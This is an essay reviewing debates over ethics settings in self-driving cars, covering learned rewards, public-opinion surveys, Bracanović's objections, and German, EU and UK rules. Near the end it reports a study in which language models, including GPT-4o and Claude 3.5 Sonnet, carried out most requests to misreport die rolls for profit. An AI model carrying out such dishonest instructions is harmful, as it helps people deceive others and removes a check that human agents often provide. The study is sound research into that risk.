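The Kantian network learned to stay on course every time. Mbrice and colleagues treat this only as a check that the training worked, because a program that ignored the road could get the same result. The utilitarian network gave the codebook's answer in only 42.5% of the test scenarios when it learned from the raters. When the team removed the human feedback and trained it on the environment's reward alone, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

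Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most people, and that the network learned human ethics as people practise it. If they are right, training a car on ordinary people's reactions may make it follow public preferences but is unlikely to make it utilitarian.

The experiment is weak evidence for this. The network trained with human feedback never swerved left, although that was the correct answer in half the scenarios. A dislike of swerving would make it avoid both directions, and no obvious moral preference would rule out only the left. A preference for sacrificing the passenger does not easily explain the low score either, since the codebook counts only pedestrians, and a car that sacrificed its passenger to spare them would often be correct. The paper's training curves suggest that the learned reward was fitting noise in the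 raters' answers. The experiment also had only two raters, too few to distinguish the public's preferences from their own.

### Public opinion as evidence for regulation

Even a perfect measurement of what people prefer would not show that they are right. *The Immoral Machine* (2020), an attack by the philosopher John Harris that Paulo and colleagues discuss, compares the Moral Machine to deciding whether the earth is flat by asking people what they would like the answer to be. Harris also objects that the website collects "ill informed, unconsidered preferences", whereas public morality develops slowly through history, art and experience. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that combined preferences are still only facts about what people think, and that there may be no way of combining them that produces a justification. If a culture places less value on the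 members of an ethnic minority, cars built on its preferences will do the same.

Paulo and colleagues reply that this does not make the public's preferences irrelevant to law. Democracies regularly turn majority preferences into law within constitutional limits, and moral experts may be no more reliable than the public. They cite a study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found no evidence that philosophical expertise makes people's moral judgements less sensitive to the order or wording of the cases. They also quote Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's creators, who thought it unfortunate that Germany's ethics commission gave citizens no chance to state their preferences, especially when its specialists disagreed.

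Public preferences deserve less weight when a majority votes to put an identifiable minority at risk, as when a population that is 70% elderly votes to save the elderly over the young. The same concern applies to choices between passengers and pedestrians where most voters seldom travel by car or seldom walk. A preference for saving the larger group is easier to defend because hardly anyone knows in advance which group they will be in.

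In *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025), Paulo and Kirchmair propose a way to use public opinion without simply obeying it. They start from collective reflective equilibrium, a method that compares public preferences with established moral theories and favours policies that both support. Researchers first try to remove preferences that result from bias or a badly designed survey. If the outcome is still unclear, Paulo and Kirchmair use human rights as a tie-breaker. In their example, age, survey results depend on how researchers ask the question, and moral theories conflict. Utilitarians have a reason to save people with more years ahead of them, while Kantians reject any distinction based on personal features. The right to equal treatment settles the matter in favour of ignoring age, as German law already requires.

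Hölzer, who also works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, welcomes the proposal but thinks it leaves the balance between opinion and theory largely unspecified. Human rights may rule out some policies without settling which of the rest to choose. He adds that today's cars can't reliably detect a person's age, gender or social status, or always count the people in front of them, so surveys should ask about choices a car could really make.

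This defence justifies using surveys as evidence in a political decision, where legislators can reject a prejudiced majority view and ask people to reconsider. It gives much less support to a system like that of Noothigattu and colleagues, in which average preferences directly determine who dies in cases the law doesn't cover.

### What is left for the passenger

In a car that follows public preferences, a passenger can influence the setting only as a voter or survey participant. If she would rather die than kill a pedestrian, the car might still kill the pedestrian to save her, which is the kind of paternalism Millar objects to.

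However, Moral Machine visitors were so evenly split between pedestrians and passengers that their answers hardly justify overruling her. Engineers also can't convert a 55% preference for pedestrians into a passenger weight of 0.45. Noothigattu and colleagues similarly argue that people who prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time don't necessarily value the young patient's life nine times as much. Paulo and Kirchmair's tie-breaker does not obviously help either, because passengers and pedestrians have the same right to life.

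A legislature could therefore use public opinion to limit the knob rather than replace it. Surveys could directly measure how much risk people think a passenger should have to accept to save a stranger, and passengers could choose any setting within the range that most people found acceptable. Gros and colleagues suggest goal functions for groups with different values. Letting riders choose among these could serve a similar purpose, although Gros and colleagues do not propose it.

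Leaving some choice to passengers would also protect minority views better than averaging does. If 20% of passengers held an unusual view about their own protection, about 20% of trips would follow it, much as under a randomised dictatorship, where one randomly chosen person's view decides each case. But that person usually has no stake in the crash, whereas a passenger who chooses her car's setting decides how much other people should risk for her.

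## The case for no setting that chooses between lives

An ethics setting gives the car a rule for putting some people's lives ahead of others', whoever chooses the setting. The philosopher Tomislav Bracanović thinks no car should have such a rule. He accepts that an impartial mandatory setting would save the most lives. But he argues that personal and mandatory settings both do serious moral damage, meaning that they violate basic principles of both utilitarianism and its rival, deontology, which judges acts by duties and by what people owe one another. If he is right, the remaining option is a car that cannot choose one human life over another.

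### Against personal and mandatory settings

Bracanović assumes that most passengers would tell the car to protect them at anyone's expense. For a deontologist, acting from selfish motives is the opposite of acting morally, and a passenger who ranked strangers by race, sex or age would not be acting morally either. A selfish setting also breaks Immanuel Kant's rule against treating a person merely as a means. Someone who orders a pizza uses the delivery driver as a means, but the driver has agreed to this and earns a wage. Bracanović contrasts this with a plane crash survivor on a desert island who kills the only other survivor in his sleep and eats him to stay alive until rescuers come. He thinks a selfish setting resembles this killing, because pedestrians have not agreed to die so that a passenger can live. Utilitarians would also object, because the setting favours the passenger and,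 according to the prisoner's dilemma argument, leads to more deaths.

Much of this argument depends on assuming that passengers would choose selfishly. The old woman in Millar's example, who would always die to save a child, has no selfish motive and uses nobody. Bracanović concedes that a personal setting need not be selfish, but he relies on Gogoll and Müller's prediction that unselfish passengers would eventually give up their unselfish settings. A knob that turned only from impartial to altruistic would avoid most of his objections to personal settings.

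A mandatory setting is impartial, but the state imposes it. The car would carry out an official decision in the situations where a person's own moral judgement may matter most, and Bracanović doubts that "ethics setting" is the right name for this. He argues that the state would also be using people merely as means, since cars would kill some of them to save a larger number. He thinks the same objection applies when humans make the choice, and imagines a device that freezes time just before a crash so that a committee of experts can debate whom to sacrifice. If the committee doesn't consult the people in danger, it wrongs them just as the software would. A referendum in favour of the setting wouldn't justify it either, just as a vote doesn't settle whether capital punishment is right.

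The objection about moral judgement also applies to Bracanović's own proposal. If a car has no ethics setting, a passenger who would rather hit a wall than a child cannot tell it to hit the wall. The state would still keep her from acting on her own view, even though it would not be telling her what is right.

### The transplant and the survival lottery

Bracanović argues that utilitarians should also reject a mandatory setting, and starts with an example from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Five hospital patients are dying, and each needs a different organ. A healthy man with the right tissue type is in the hospital for routine tests, and doctors could save all five by killing him and transplanting his organs. Most utilitarians reject this, although counting lives seems to favour it, because they also consider what would happen once people knew that hospitals did such things. Patients would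 stop trusting doctors and stay away, and in the long run more people might die. Doctors would also make mistakes about whom to sacrifice and when.

In 1975 John Harris, the philosopher who later attacked the Moral Machine, described a "survival lottery" in which everyone has a number. Whenever two or more dying patients need organs, a computer, not a doctor, picks a suitable donor at random, and doctors kill that person. The choice doesn't depend on anyone's prejudices, but Harris recognised that the scheme would still cause terror and distress.

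Bracanović argues that a mandatory setting is a similar scheme. Just as the man in room 306 would die because he happened to visit that hospital that day, a pedestrian would die because she happened to cross a street when several other people were in danger nearby. He expects the setting to frighten people more than the transplants would, because a matching donor and five such patients rarely end up in one hospital, but almost everyone uses the roads. A version that also considered people's health, profession or criminal record would be even worse, because people would suspect the state of discrimination and engineers might be unable to explain the software's decisions.

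He accepts that refusing to choose will lead to more deaths. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that self-driving cars without ethics settings would prevent 80% of road deaths and that ethics settings would prevent the other 20%. In a country with 3,000 road deaths a year, rejecting the settings would then mean 600 more deaths annually. This assumption greatly overstates the benefit of ethics settings, since a setting that chooses who dies cannot prevent every death. He argues that people already reject some ways of saving lives, such as torturing kidnappers or paying ransoms.

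### Using a person or endangering her

The survivor on the island needs the other man's body for food, and the doctors need the healthy patient's organs, so neither plan would work without the victim. When a car swerves away from five people and hits a passer-by, her presence does nothing to save them. If she weren't there, the swerve would still save the five, and nobody would die. The same is true of a passenger whose car hits a wall to spare pedestrians.

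Kirchmair (2023) recounts a related distinction from Judith Jarvis Thomson in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. Thomson asked why it seems acceptable to turn a trolley away from five people and toward one, but not to push a fat man off a bridge to stop it. One of her suggestions was that turning the trolley does something to the threat, whereas pushing the man does something to a person. Swerving a car redirects the threat, so it is closer to turning the trolley than to pushing the man. A few crashes might be different, such as one in which a car with failed brakes steers into a smaller car to slow itself down.

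Bracanović could instead argue from consent that people treat someone merely as a means whenever they do something to her that she would not agree to. But the five people in the road have not agreed to die either, so a car that stays on course fails the same test. A person might also reasonably agree in advance to a rule that makes her own death less likely, even if the rule later kills her. These objections don't show that swerving is right, because the passer-by may have a right not to have danger steered toward her, which is close to Lawlor's reason for keeping cars off the pavement. A deontologist can appeal to that right without claiming that the car used her.

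### How much fear there would be

A mandatory setting that minimised harm would lower most people's total risk of dying, but this alone doesn't answer the argument about fear. As Bracanović points out, supporters of the survival lottery could make the same claim for it, and people would still dread the lottery.

A better answer is that the lottery threatens people who are otherwise safe. Doctors could come for a healthy woman at home, whereas a pedestrian is already a few steps from moving cars, and human drivers sometimes swerve into people without causing general terror. The setting would add a small chance of dying in a deliberate swerve but remove a larger chance of dying in some other way. People may still dread a deliberate killing more than an accident, and Bracanović suggests that they might care more about protecting their families than about statistics. He adds that he is comparing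 the cases, not settling how people would feel. But a utilitarian has to settle that, because the argument works only if the fear would do more harm than the saved lives would do good.

Even slight fear of a mandatory setting might outweigh its benefits. Suppose that, compared with no setting, it saves 30 people a year in a country of 50 million and kills 10 who would otherwise have lived. If each life is valued at $5 million, the net gain of 20 lives is worth $100 million, or $2 per person. But each person's chance of being one of the 10 is only 1 in 5 million a year, which gives them little reason to be afraid.

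Drivers who refuse to buy a car that might sacrifice them are the closest equivalent to patients who avoid hospitals. Bonnefon and colleagues' survey gives some evidence of this reluctance, but Bracanović offers no evidence of general fear among pedestrians. If buyers' reluctance is the problem, a regulator could also solve it by giving passengers more protection, which would still be a setting that chooses between lives.

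### A car always follows some rule

One objection is that software with no explicit rule about lives still picks a path, so leaving out the setting would in effect give every car the same one.

Bracanović's definition of a car with no ethics setting suggests a reply to the objection, though he doesn't address it directly. Such a car may have rules for emergencies, as long as none lets it choose one human life over another. A car that brakes hard and stays in its lane would do the same thing whether there was one person ahead, five people or a fallen tree. Its makers would know that this rule will kill some people, as officials know that any speed limit will, but the car would never compare one possible victim with another.

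This answers the complaint that the car weighs lives. The makers are still responsible for choosing the rule, however, and their choice affects how many people die. Suppose that a car with one passenger cannot stop in time and that each outcome is certain. The number of deaths would be:

| Situation | Stay in lane | Choose at random (average) | Egoistic setting | Impartial setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
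| Five pedestrians ahead, one passer-by at the side | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Five pedestrians ahead, a wall at the side | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| A lorry ahead, five pedestrians at the side | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

If these situations were equally common, staying in lane and egoism would each kill 11 people across the three cases, compared with 9 for choosing at random and 3 for the impartial setting. Bracanović claims that cars with no ethics setting would cause fewer deaths than cars with personal settings. That depends on which situations are common and on what the car does by default, which he doesn't specify.

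Kirchmair argues that staying on course and choosing at random both need a justification, because each can leave a larger group to die when the car could have saved it. If the law doesn't require a particular rule, private companies will choose one.

### The German Ethics Commission

Germany has gone furthest in turning the objection to weighing lives into official rules. In 2016 the transport ministry (BMVI) appointed a 14-member commission that included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired it. The commission's report, BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules.

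The Commission wanted manufacturers to prevent dilemmas through defensive driving, better brakes and limits on where the cars may go. If harm is unavoidable, the car must put human life before animals and property. The Commission thought that no program could choose between human lives in a way that was ethically beyond question. A court may excuse a human driver who kills one person to save several, but the Commission doubted that programmers could turn such judgements into a general rule in advance.

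The Commission illustrated its worry about autonomy with a car on a hillside road and children playing ahead. A human driver could go over the cliff and die, or stay on the road and risk killing the children. In a highly automated car, the programmer or a learning system makes that choice. Even if the choice matches what most people think is right, the person in the car no longer makes a life-and-death decision for themselves. The Commission also warned against a paternalistic state that prescribes the correct ethical choice. Bracanović cites this passage against mandatory settings, but Millar could equally cite it in favour of letting passengers choose.

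The Commission's rule on unavoidable accidents forbids any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids "offsetting" victims, which means treating some people's deaths as justified because others are saved. Yet under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The Commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed. Software that minimises the number of victims could be acceptable for the same reason, if it lowers every road user's risk equally.

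Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2006 that the state may not sacrifice the innocent people on a hijacked plane to save others. Self-driving cars differ from that case because the people on the plane are identifiable, whereas nobody knows whom a car's software will kill. The Technical University of Munich's interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* draws the same distinction. It adds that the severity of injuries matters, so a car should graze several people rather than kill one.

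Despite the comparison with vaccination, the Commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It then allowed a possible exception for cases in which several people are already in immediate danger, and admitted that its members could not agree. Kirchmair finds the reasoning confused. The condition that a rule lower everyone's risk equally is also hard to meet. A rule that sacrifices the passenger to spare five pedestrians raises the risk for someone who goes nearly everywhere by car. A rule for choosing between groups of pedestrians comes closer to meeting the condition, since hardly anyone is regularly in the smaller group.

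### What German law requires

Germany's 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving wrote some of these rules into the country's road traffic law, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), which the Bundesministerium der Justiz, the justice ministry, publishes. The Act covers vehicles that drive themselves within an approved area. Their accident-avoidance systems must meet these conditions:

- The system must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
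- If the car cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, such as life or property, the system must consider how important each is and give human life the highest priority.
- If the car cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, the system must not give any further weight to personal characteristics.

The Act also requires that passengers be able to switch off the driving system, after which the car stops itself in as safe a place as possible. The Act doesn't provide for them to choose an ethics setting.

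In a memorandum published with the bill, the German government explained that it preferred a general rule because any list of specific dilemmas would be incomplete. It also noted that the rule had to respect human dignity and the right to life. Kirchmair points out that the legislature left out the Commission's ban on offsetting victims. The Act is therefore less strict than Bracanović's position, which would rule out choosing between people by their number as well as by who they are.

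A 2022 regulation published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz adds a rule about passengers. A car must avoid a collision if it can do so by emergency braking or by a swerve that endangers nobody inside or outside the car. If it can save its passengers from a life-threatening collision only by risking other people's lives, it must not give those people less protection than its passengers. Kirchmair reports that this is known as the "Mercedes rule", after a company representative's remark about putting passengers first. The rule excludes an egoistic setting and apparently any passenger weight above 0.5.

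Bitkom, the digital industry's association, says in its proposals *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that the regulation is still the framework for driverless cars in Germany. But it complains that the move from trials to regular service has stalled. Courts have therefore probably had few chances to interpret these rules.

### Whether "passenger" is a personal characteristic

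If being a passenger counted as a personal characteristic, the 2021 Act would forbid every setting on the ethical knob except 0.5, even one that sacrifices the passenger. The wording gives little support for this reading. The memorandum's examples are age, sex, and physical or mental constitution, which people have wherever they go, whereas being a passenger is a role that ends with the trip.

The German Commission also treated a person's role separately from personal features. Right after forbidding distinctions by such features, it added that people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who don't, so it evidently thought that role could matter. The 2022 regulation would also be largely redundant if the Act already ruled out any preference between passengers and other people.

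But the memorandum's list is not exhaustive, and a court could add to it. A robotaxi passenger may have no more influence over the car than a pedestrian, and a child in the back seat has none. If the ban exists because every life has equal worth, it could apply to distinctions between passengers and pedestrians as well as those based on age or sex.

The more natural reading is that German law forbids cars to put passengers first but allows them to put passengers last, since it doesn't expressly forbid this. That would let a passenger choose to have the car sacrifice her to save a pedestrian. A state that required this sacrifice of everyone would contradict the Commission, which held that nobody has a duty to die for others in an emergency. The Commission's report isn't law, but the Commission based that view on human dignity, which the German constitution protects.

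The Commission's rule is less clear about people in other cars, because they also help create the risks of traffic. The 2022 regulation avoids this problem by protecting other road users as well as uninvolved third parties.

### Rules outside Germany

The European Union adopted similar wording in its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, which Kirchmair quotes. A car must not weigh personal characteristics when a risk to life is unavoidable, and must not prioritise the people inside it over those outside. It should also take road users' vulnerability into account. This could justify extra care around cyclists. But an old man is usually more vulnerable than a young one, and giving him extra protection for that reason might break the rule on personal characteristics. The regulation also requires cars to minimise risks, but doesn't specify whether they may steer toward a smaller group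 to save a larger one. Kirchmair thinks either interpretation is possible.

EU regulations apply directly in Italy. Italy's "Smart Road" decree, as issued in 2018, covers trials in which a human supervisor can take control, and has no separate rule for choosing between lives. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to prepare safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act itself doesn't settle whether a car may count lives, consider personal characteristics or put its passengers first.

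United Nations Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems that rely on a driver to take over when asked. It requires a car to avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another one. It doesn't specify whom the car should protect when every manoeuvre would cause a collision.

Britain, Italy and Germany are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. Kirchmair argues that the Convention neither forbids nor requires cars to save the larger group. Unlike the German constitution, the Convention doesn't expressly guarantee human dignity, so the German objection to offsetting lives may be weaker elsewhere. Kirchmair leans toward saving the larger group because states have a duty to protect life, and because software usually compares the chances of avoiding harm rather than selecting anyone for certain death. According to Kirchmair,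 an expert group that advised the European Commission declined to give a concrete solution for every dilemma and recommended involving the public (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*).

In 2023, Kirchmair found no US federal or state rule on these dilemmas. Arizona, for example, requires a car to reach a "minimal risk condition", meaning one that reduces the risk of a crash, if its driving system fails. The requirement doesn't cover what a working system should do when it can't avoid hitting someone, so manufacturers have to choose the default themselves.

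## What people choose for themselves and for others

Supporters of a personal setting and supporters of a mandatory one disagree partly about what passengers would choose. Gogoll and Müller expect passengers who can choose freely to put themselves first. If most would not, the prisoner's dilemma is a much weaker reason to take the choice away.

### Approving of one car and buying another

In 2015, Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys of 1,928 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants also rated the most moral way to program a car on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths), and the median was 85.

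Approval of sacrificing the passenger rose with the number of pedestrians saved. Among the 451 participants in the second survey, it averaged 23% for one pedestrian and was already strong for five, the number in Johanna's case.

Participants were less favourable to cars that would sacrifice their passengers when asked about buying one. In the third survey, 259 people rated how likely they were to buy two kinds of car. The median rating was 50 out of 100 for a car that always protected its passengers. It was 19 for a car that minimised deaths, when participants imagined that it would sacrifice them and a family member. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but 33 as one to buy.

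Gogoll and Müller's argument depends on this pattern, though the fourth survey shows a milder form of it. Participants cut the self-sacrificing car's share by only about a third when they thought about their own purchase. The score of 50 for the protective car suggests that many people in 2015 were lukewarm about buying any self-driving car.

Participants also did not want the law to require cars to sacrifice their passengers. Among 376 people asked about such a law, average support stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every version, even with ten lives at stake. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. In the invented country with a million cars, the impartial rule would lead to more deaths overall if it put off more than 1.2% of drivers. If even a twentieth of the 38-point drop carried over into sales, the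 loss would exceed that limit. Bonnefon and colleagues warn, however, that they measured opinion when the issue had only just become public, and that it may change.

### Passenger or pedestrian

Bonnefon and colleagues asked people to imagine themselves inside the car. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, also asked people to imagine being the pedestrian. They ran seven studies, six of them online. In the first, a car had to kill either its only passenger or one pedestrian on a crossing. Participants imagined being one of the two or an observer, and had either five seconds or thirty to choose. The table gives the percentage in each group who chose to kill the pedestrian:

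| Imagined role | Five seconds | Thirty seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Observer | 23.8% | 38.1% |
| Passenger | 23.1% | 42.2% |

People tended to protect the person they had imagined being. The odds of choosing to kill the pedestrian were 1.64 times as high among people who imagined being the passenger as among those who imagined being the pedestrian, although the estimate is rough (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 2.65). The five-second time limit had a larger effect, cutting those odds by more than half. Yet most people in every group chose to kill the passenger, including those who imagined being the passenger and had time to think.

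In a second study, the car was heading for a wall and would kill the pedestrian only if it swerved. The answers barely changed, so participants were not simply choosing to swerve or to stay on course. When the car carried two passengers, the odds that participants chose to kill the pedestrian almost doubled, but those who answered as passengers and had thirty seconds to decide still split evenly. Making one of the two passengers a child had no clear effect.

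Moving the passenger from the front seat to the back more than doubled the odds that participants would spare him, although he controlled nothing in either seat. Among people who imagined being the passenger, the share who chose to kill the pedestrian rose from 18% to 45%. Frank and colleagues think participants treated the person in the front as a driver and held him partly responsible. If so, surveys that show the passenger in the driver's seat may overstate how willing people are to sacrifice a robotaxi rider in the back.

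These studies have two weaknesses. In the first study, Frank and colleagues randomly assigned participants to groups, then dropped about a quarter of them for answering too slowly or too quickly. The hurried and unhurried groups may therefore have differed in more than the time they had. Participants were also slightly more likely to spare a pedestrian who crossed at a red light than one who crossed legally, which is the opposite of the Moral Machine result.

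The format of the question may matter as much as the imagined role. When sacrificing the passenger would save one other person, 23% of the people Bonnefon and colleagues surveyed approved of it, whereas about 70% of participants in the first study by Frank and colleagues chose it. Both groups were Americans answering online, but the first judged whether a car should sacrifice its passenger, while the second clicked on one of two pictures, each showing a death.

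### Choosing without knowing one's role

Someone who doesn't know whether she will be in the car or in front of it can't favour herself. Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, put 239 Italians in roughly this position. A car with one passenger could not stop for three pedestrians, and participants chose a manoeuvre by looking at each person's chance of survival. The last column adds up the chances in each row:

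| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Pedestrian 1 | Pedestrian 2 | Pedestrian 3 | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger-first | 99% | 1% | 1% | 99% | 2.00 |
| Utilitarian | 1% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 2.98 |
| Maximin | 42% | 38% | 38% | 90% | 2.08 |

Participants first saw the percentages with no roles attached, then saw the roles without knowing which was theirs, and finally learned their own role. Half were the passenger and half were the first pedestrian.

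| What participants knew | Passenger-first | Utilitarian | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival chances only | 3.8% | 63.6% | 32.6% |
| Everyone's role except their own | 6.3% | 51.9% | 41.8% |
| That they were the passenger | 28.3% | 27.5% | 44.2% |
| That they were a pedestrian | 5.0% | 72.3% | 22.7% |

Learning that they were the passenger made people much more selfish, but 72% of them still gave up a 99% chance of survival. More than a quarter accepted a 1% chance of survival. The most popular choice was the maximin compromise, which many surveys don't offer. Its drawback is that it saves barely more people on average than the passenger-first manoeuvre.

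Pedestrians protected themselves too. In a follow-up with 76 people, all in the role of pedestrians, 64% chose the utilitarian manoeuvre when it would save them and about 26% when it would kill them. Passengers are therefore not unusually selfish, but they are the ones who would control the car's ethical knob.

Bruno and colleagues expected maximin to be most popular when people knew least, as Rawls's theory suggests, but found the reverse. In the follow-up, which showed the scenarios in random order, the difference disappeared, and maximin accounted for more than half of the choices people made without knowing their role. These results don't clearly support either Contissa and colleagues, who argue that people behind the veil of ignorance would reject maximin, or Leben, who argues that they would choose it.

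The experiment also shows how hard it is to remove self-interest. Bruno and colleagues told participants that they had even odds of being the passenger or one of the pedestrians. If that means one chance in four of being each person, the utilitarian manoeuvre gives a participant a 74.5% chance of survival, so a selfish person would choose it. If it means a one-in-two chance of being the passenger, the passenger-first manoeuvre is the selfish choice, but hardly anyone chose it. It gives a 66% chance of survival, against 50% for the utilitarian one. The results are evidence of unselfishness only if participants understood the odds in the second way.

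### How much risk people accept

Most of these cases involve certain or nearly certain death. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch asked Americans on Mechanical Turk to program a car for a range of risks (*Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, 2021). In their scenario, five pedestrians step out in a tunnel, and the car either hits them or swerves into the wall and endangers its occupant. Most participants chose to have the car swerve.

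In their first experiment, with 94 people, the risk of serious injury or death was the same for the passenger and the pedestrians, and varied from 10% to 90%. Participants were less willing to swerve when this shared risk was higher. The ethical knob can't represent that preference. When the risk is the same on both sides, it cancels out of the car's calculation, so with five pedestrians the car swerves at any setting below 5/6, whether the risk is 10% or 90%. No single passenger weight can therefore represent someone who would accept a 10% risk for five strangers but not a 90% risk. A knob that took effect only above a minimum risk would suit that person better.

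In another experiment, 111 people specified how high the pedestrians' risk had to be before the car should swerve. The average threshold rose with the passenger's own risk but always stayed below it. Such a threshold can still favor the passenger, because there were five pedestrians. An impartial passenger facing a 50% risk would swerve once each pedestrian's risk passed 10%. One who waited until it passed 25% would have a passenger weight of about 0.71, meaning she valued her own life two and a half times as much as a stranger's. Many people who choose the wall may therefore be moderately selfish.

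De Melo and colleagues also tested whether people act more selfishly when they learn that others have. In their last experiment, they told some of the 200 participants that most earlier participants had chosen the wall, and told others that most had not. The first group chose the wall more often, but many in the second group also did. This counts against Gogoll and Müller's prediction that moral passengers will eventually stop acting morally once they see others being selfish. The test is weak, however, because the prediction is about behavior over time, and each participant made only three decisions about an imaginary crash.

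### Deciding before the trip

A passenger with a knob chooses in advance, whereas a driver decides on the spot. The same three researchers had examined this difference in five experiments with 1,225 volunteers, reported in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019). Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 Americans in groups of four played a prisoner's dilemma that set comfort against the environment. Whenever their simulated car stopped, they could turn on the air conditioning or leave it off to save energy. Half decided at each stop, and half programmed the car beforehand. Over ten rounds, those who programmed their cars left the air conditioning off more often.

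De Melo and colleagues explain that programming makes the selfish short-term reward less prominent, so people think more about the wider goal. The effect persisted when participants could reprogram the car along the way and also appeared in an abstract version of the game without cars, as Carne reports in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*. Gratch says in the Army Research Laboratory's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* (2019) that the effect surprised the team, who had expected people to show less concern for others when acting through a machine.

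Two other research groups found similar results. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* reports that Chinese participants also cooperated more when they programmed a vehicle in advance. When the system chose first and participants could change its choice, a more cooperative first choice led to more cooperative final choices, which suggests that a knob's default position would matter. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, groups had to contribute enough to a common fund to avoid a shared loss. They succeeded more often when artificial agents played for them, although participants wrongly expected the agents to contribute less than people.

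But leaving the air conditioning off is a small sacrifice. Frank and colleagues found that extra time made people more willing to kill the pedestrian, which seems to conflict with the air conditioning result. The two results may involve different temptations. A hot passenger wants cool air now, and wants it less when she plans the trip at home. Nobody in the study by Frank and colleagues was in danger at either speed, so thirty seconds gave people more time to reason without removing any fear. A passenger who sets a knob at home might well be more generous than a terrified driver, but neither experiment tested this.

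### What the controls let people avoid saying

Delegation can also make people behave worse. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the numbers they reported from ten die rolls, one cent for a one and up to six cents for a six. Participants could cheat by reporting higher numbers than they saw. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others gave the job to a simple program in one of three ways. Two studies, with 597 and 801 people, gave almost the same results:

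| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think people cheat less when they have to see themselves as cheats. To cheat with rules, a participant had to write an instruction such as "if the roll is a two, report a six". With the dial, she could ask for more profit without writing a false report herself. Every position on the dial except full accuracy counted as cheating, so a simple preference for the middle could have been counted as cheating too. But the main results also held when the researchers compared the size of the reported numbers.

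This may explain much of the difference from the air-conditioning experiments. Someone who programs a car to turn on the air conditioning states exactly what it will do, and she can't pretend that the car chose it for her. Programming changes the timing of her decision. The dial let people choose a goal without choosing the act that achieved it. But explicitness can't be the whole explanation, because honesty also fell from 95% to 75% when people wrote exact rules. The tasks also differ, since one tests cooperation and the other honesty.

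The ethical knob looks uncomfortably like the dial, because a passenger can turn it to 0.8 without thinking of this as telling the car to let three people die to save her. Describing this result on a screen before she confirms the setting would make the knob more like a written rule. Asking her to put the instruction in her own words might do the same. When Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for cheating, roughly as many as with explicit rules.

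The person who receives an instruction can also be a safeguard, by refusing it. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Without extra instructions against cheating, the language models in the study, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 60% to 95%. A chauffeur might likewise refuse to put his employer's life ahead of five pedestrians, but a car with a knob would put the employer first if he set it that way, unless its makers had limited the settings.

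### When other people can see the choice

Kopecky, Jirout Košová and colleagues (2022), in *How virtue signalling makes us better*, asked 2,769 volunteers, most of them Czech, to choose among three kinds of car. The first protects its passengers over any number of other people, the second minimises deaths, and the third never changes direction if that would kill someone. Participants chose a car for themselves, first assuming that nobody could find out their choice and then assuming that anyone could see it at a glance. They also chose one for a beloved child and voted, as if in parliament, on which kind should be the only legal one.

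| Choice | Protects passengers | Minimises deaths | Stays on course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own car, secret | 45.2% | 45.2% | 9.6% |
| Own car, visible | 30.0% | 58.1% | 11.8% |
| Child's car, secret | 66.6% | 27.9% | 5.6% |
| Only legal car, secret vote | 20.6% | 66.9% | 12.5% |
| Only legal car, public vote | 17.1% | 69.9% | 13.0% |

Fewer than half chose the selfish car for themselves, even in secret, although Gogoll and Müller assumed that people would. Most did choose it when deciding as parents. People made about a third fewer selfish choices when others could see them, perhaps because they cared about their reputations.

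If these cars faced Johanna's case, the secret choices would lead to an average of 3.2 deaths each time, because the cars that stay on course would also kill the five. The average would be 2.7 with the visible choices, and 1 if a mandatory impartial setting made every car minimise deaths. Making the choices visible would therefore close less than a quarter of the gap between secret free choice and the mandatory setting.

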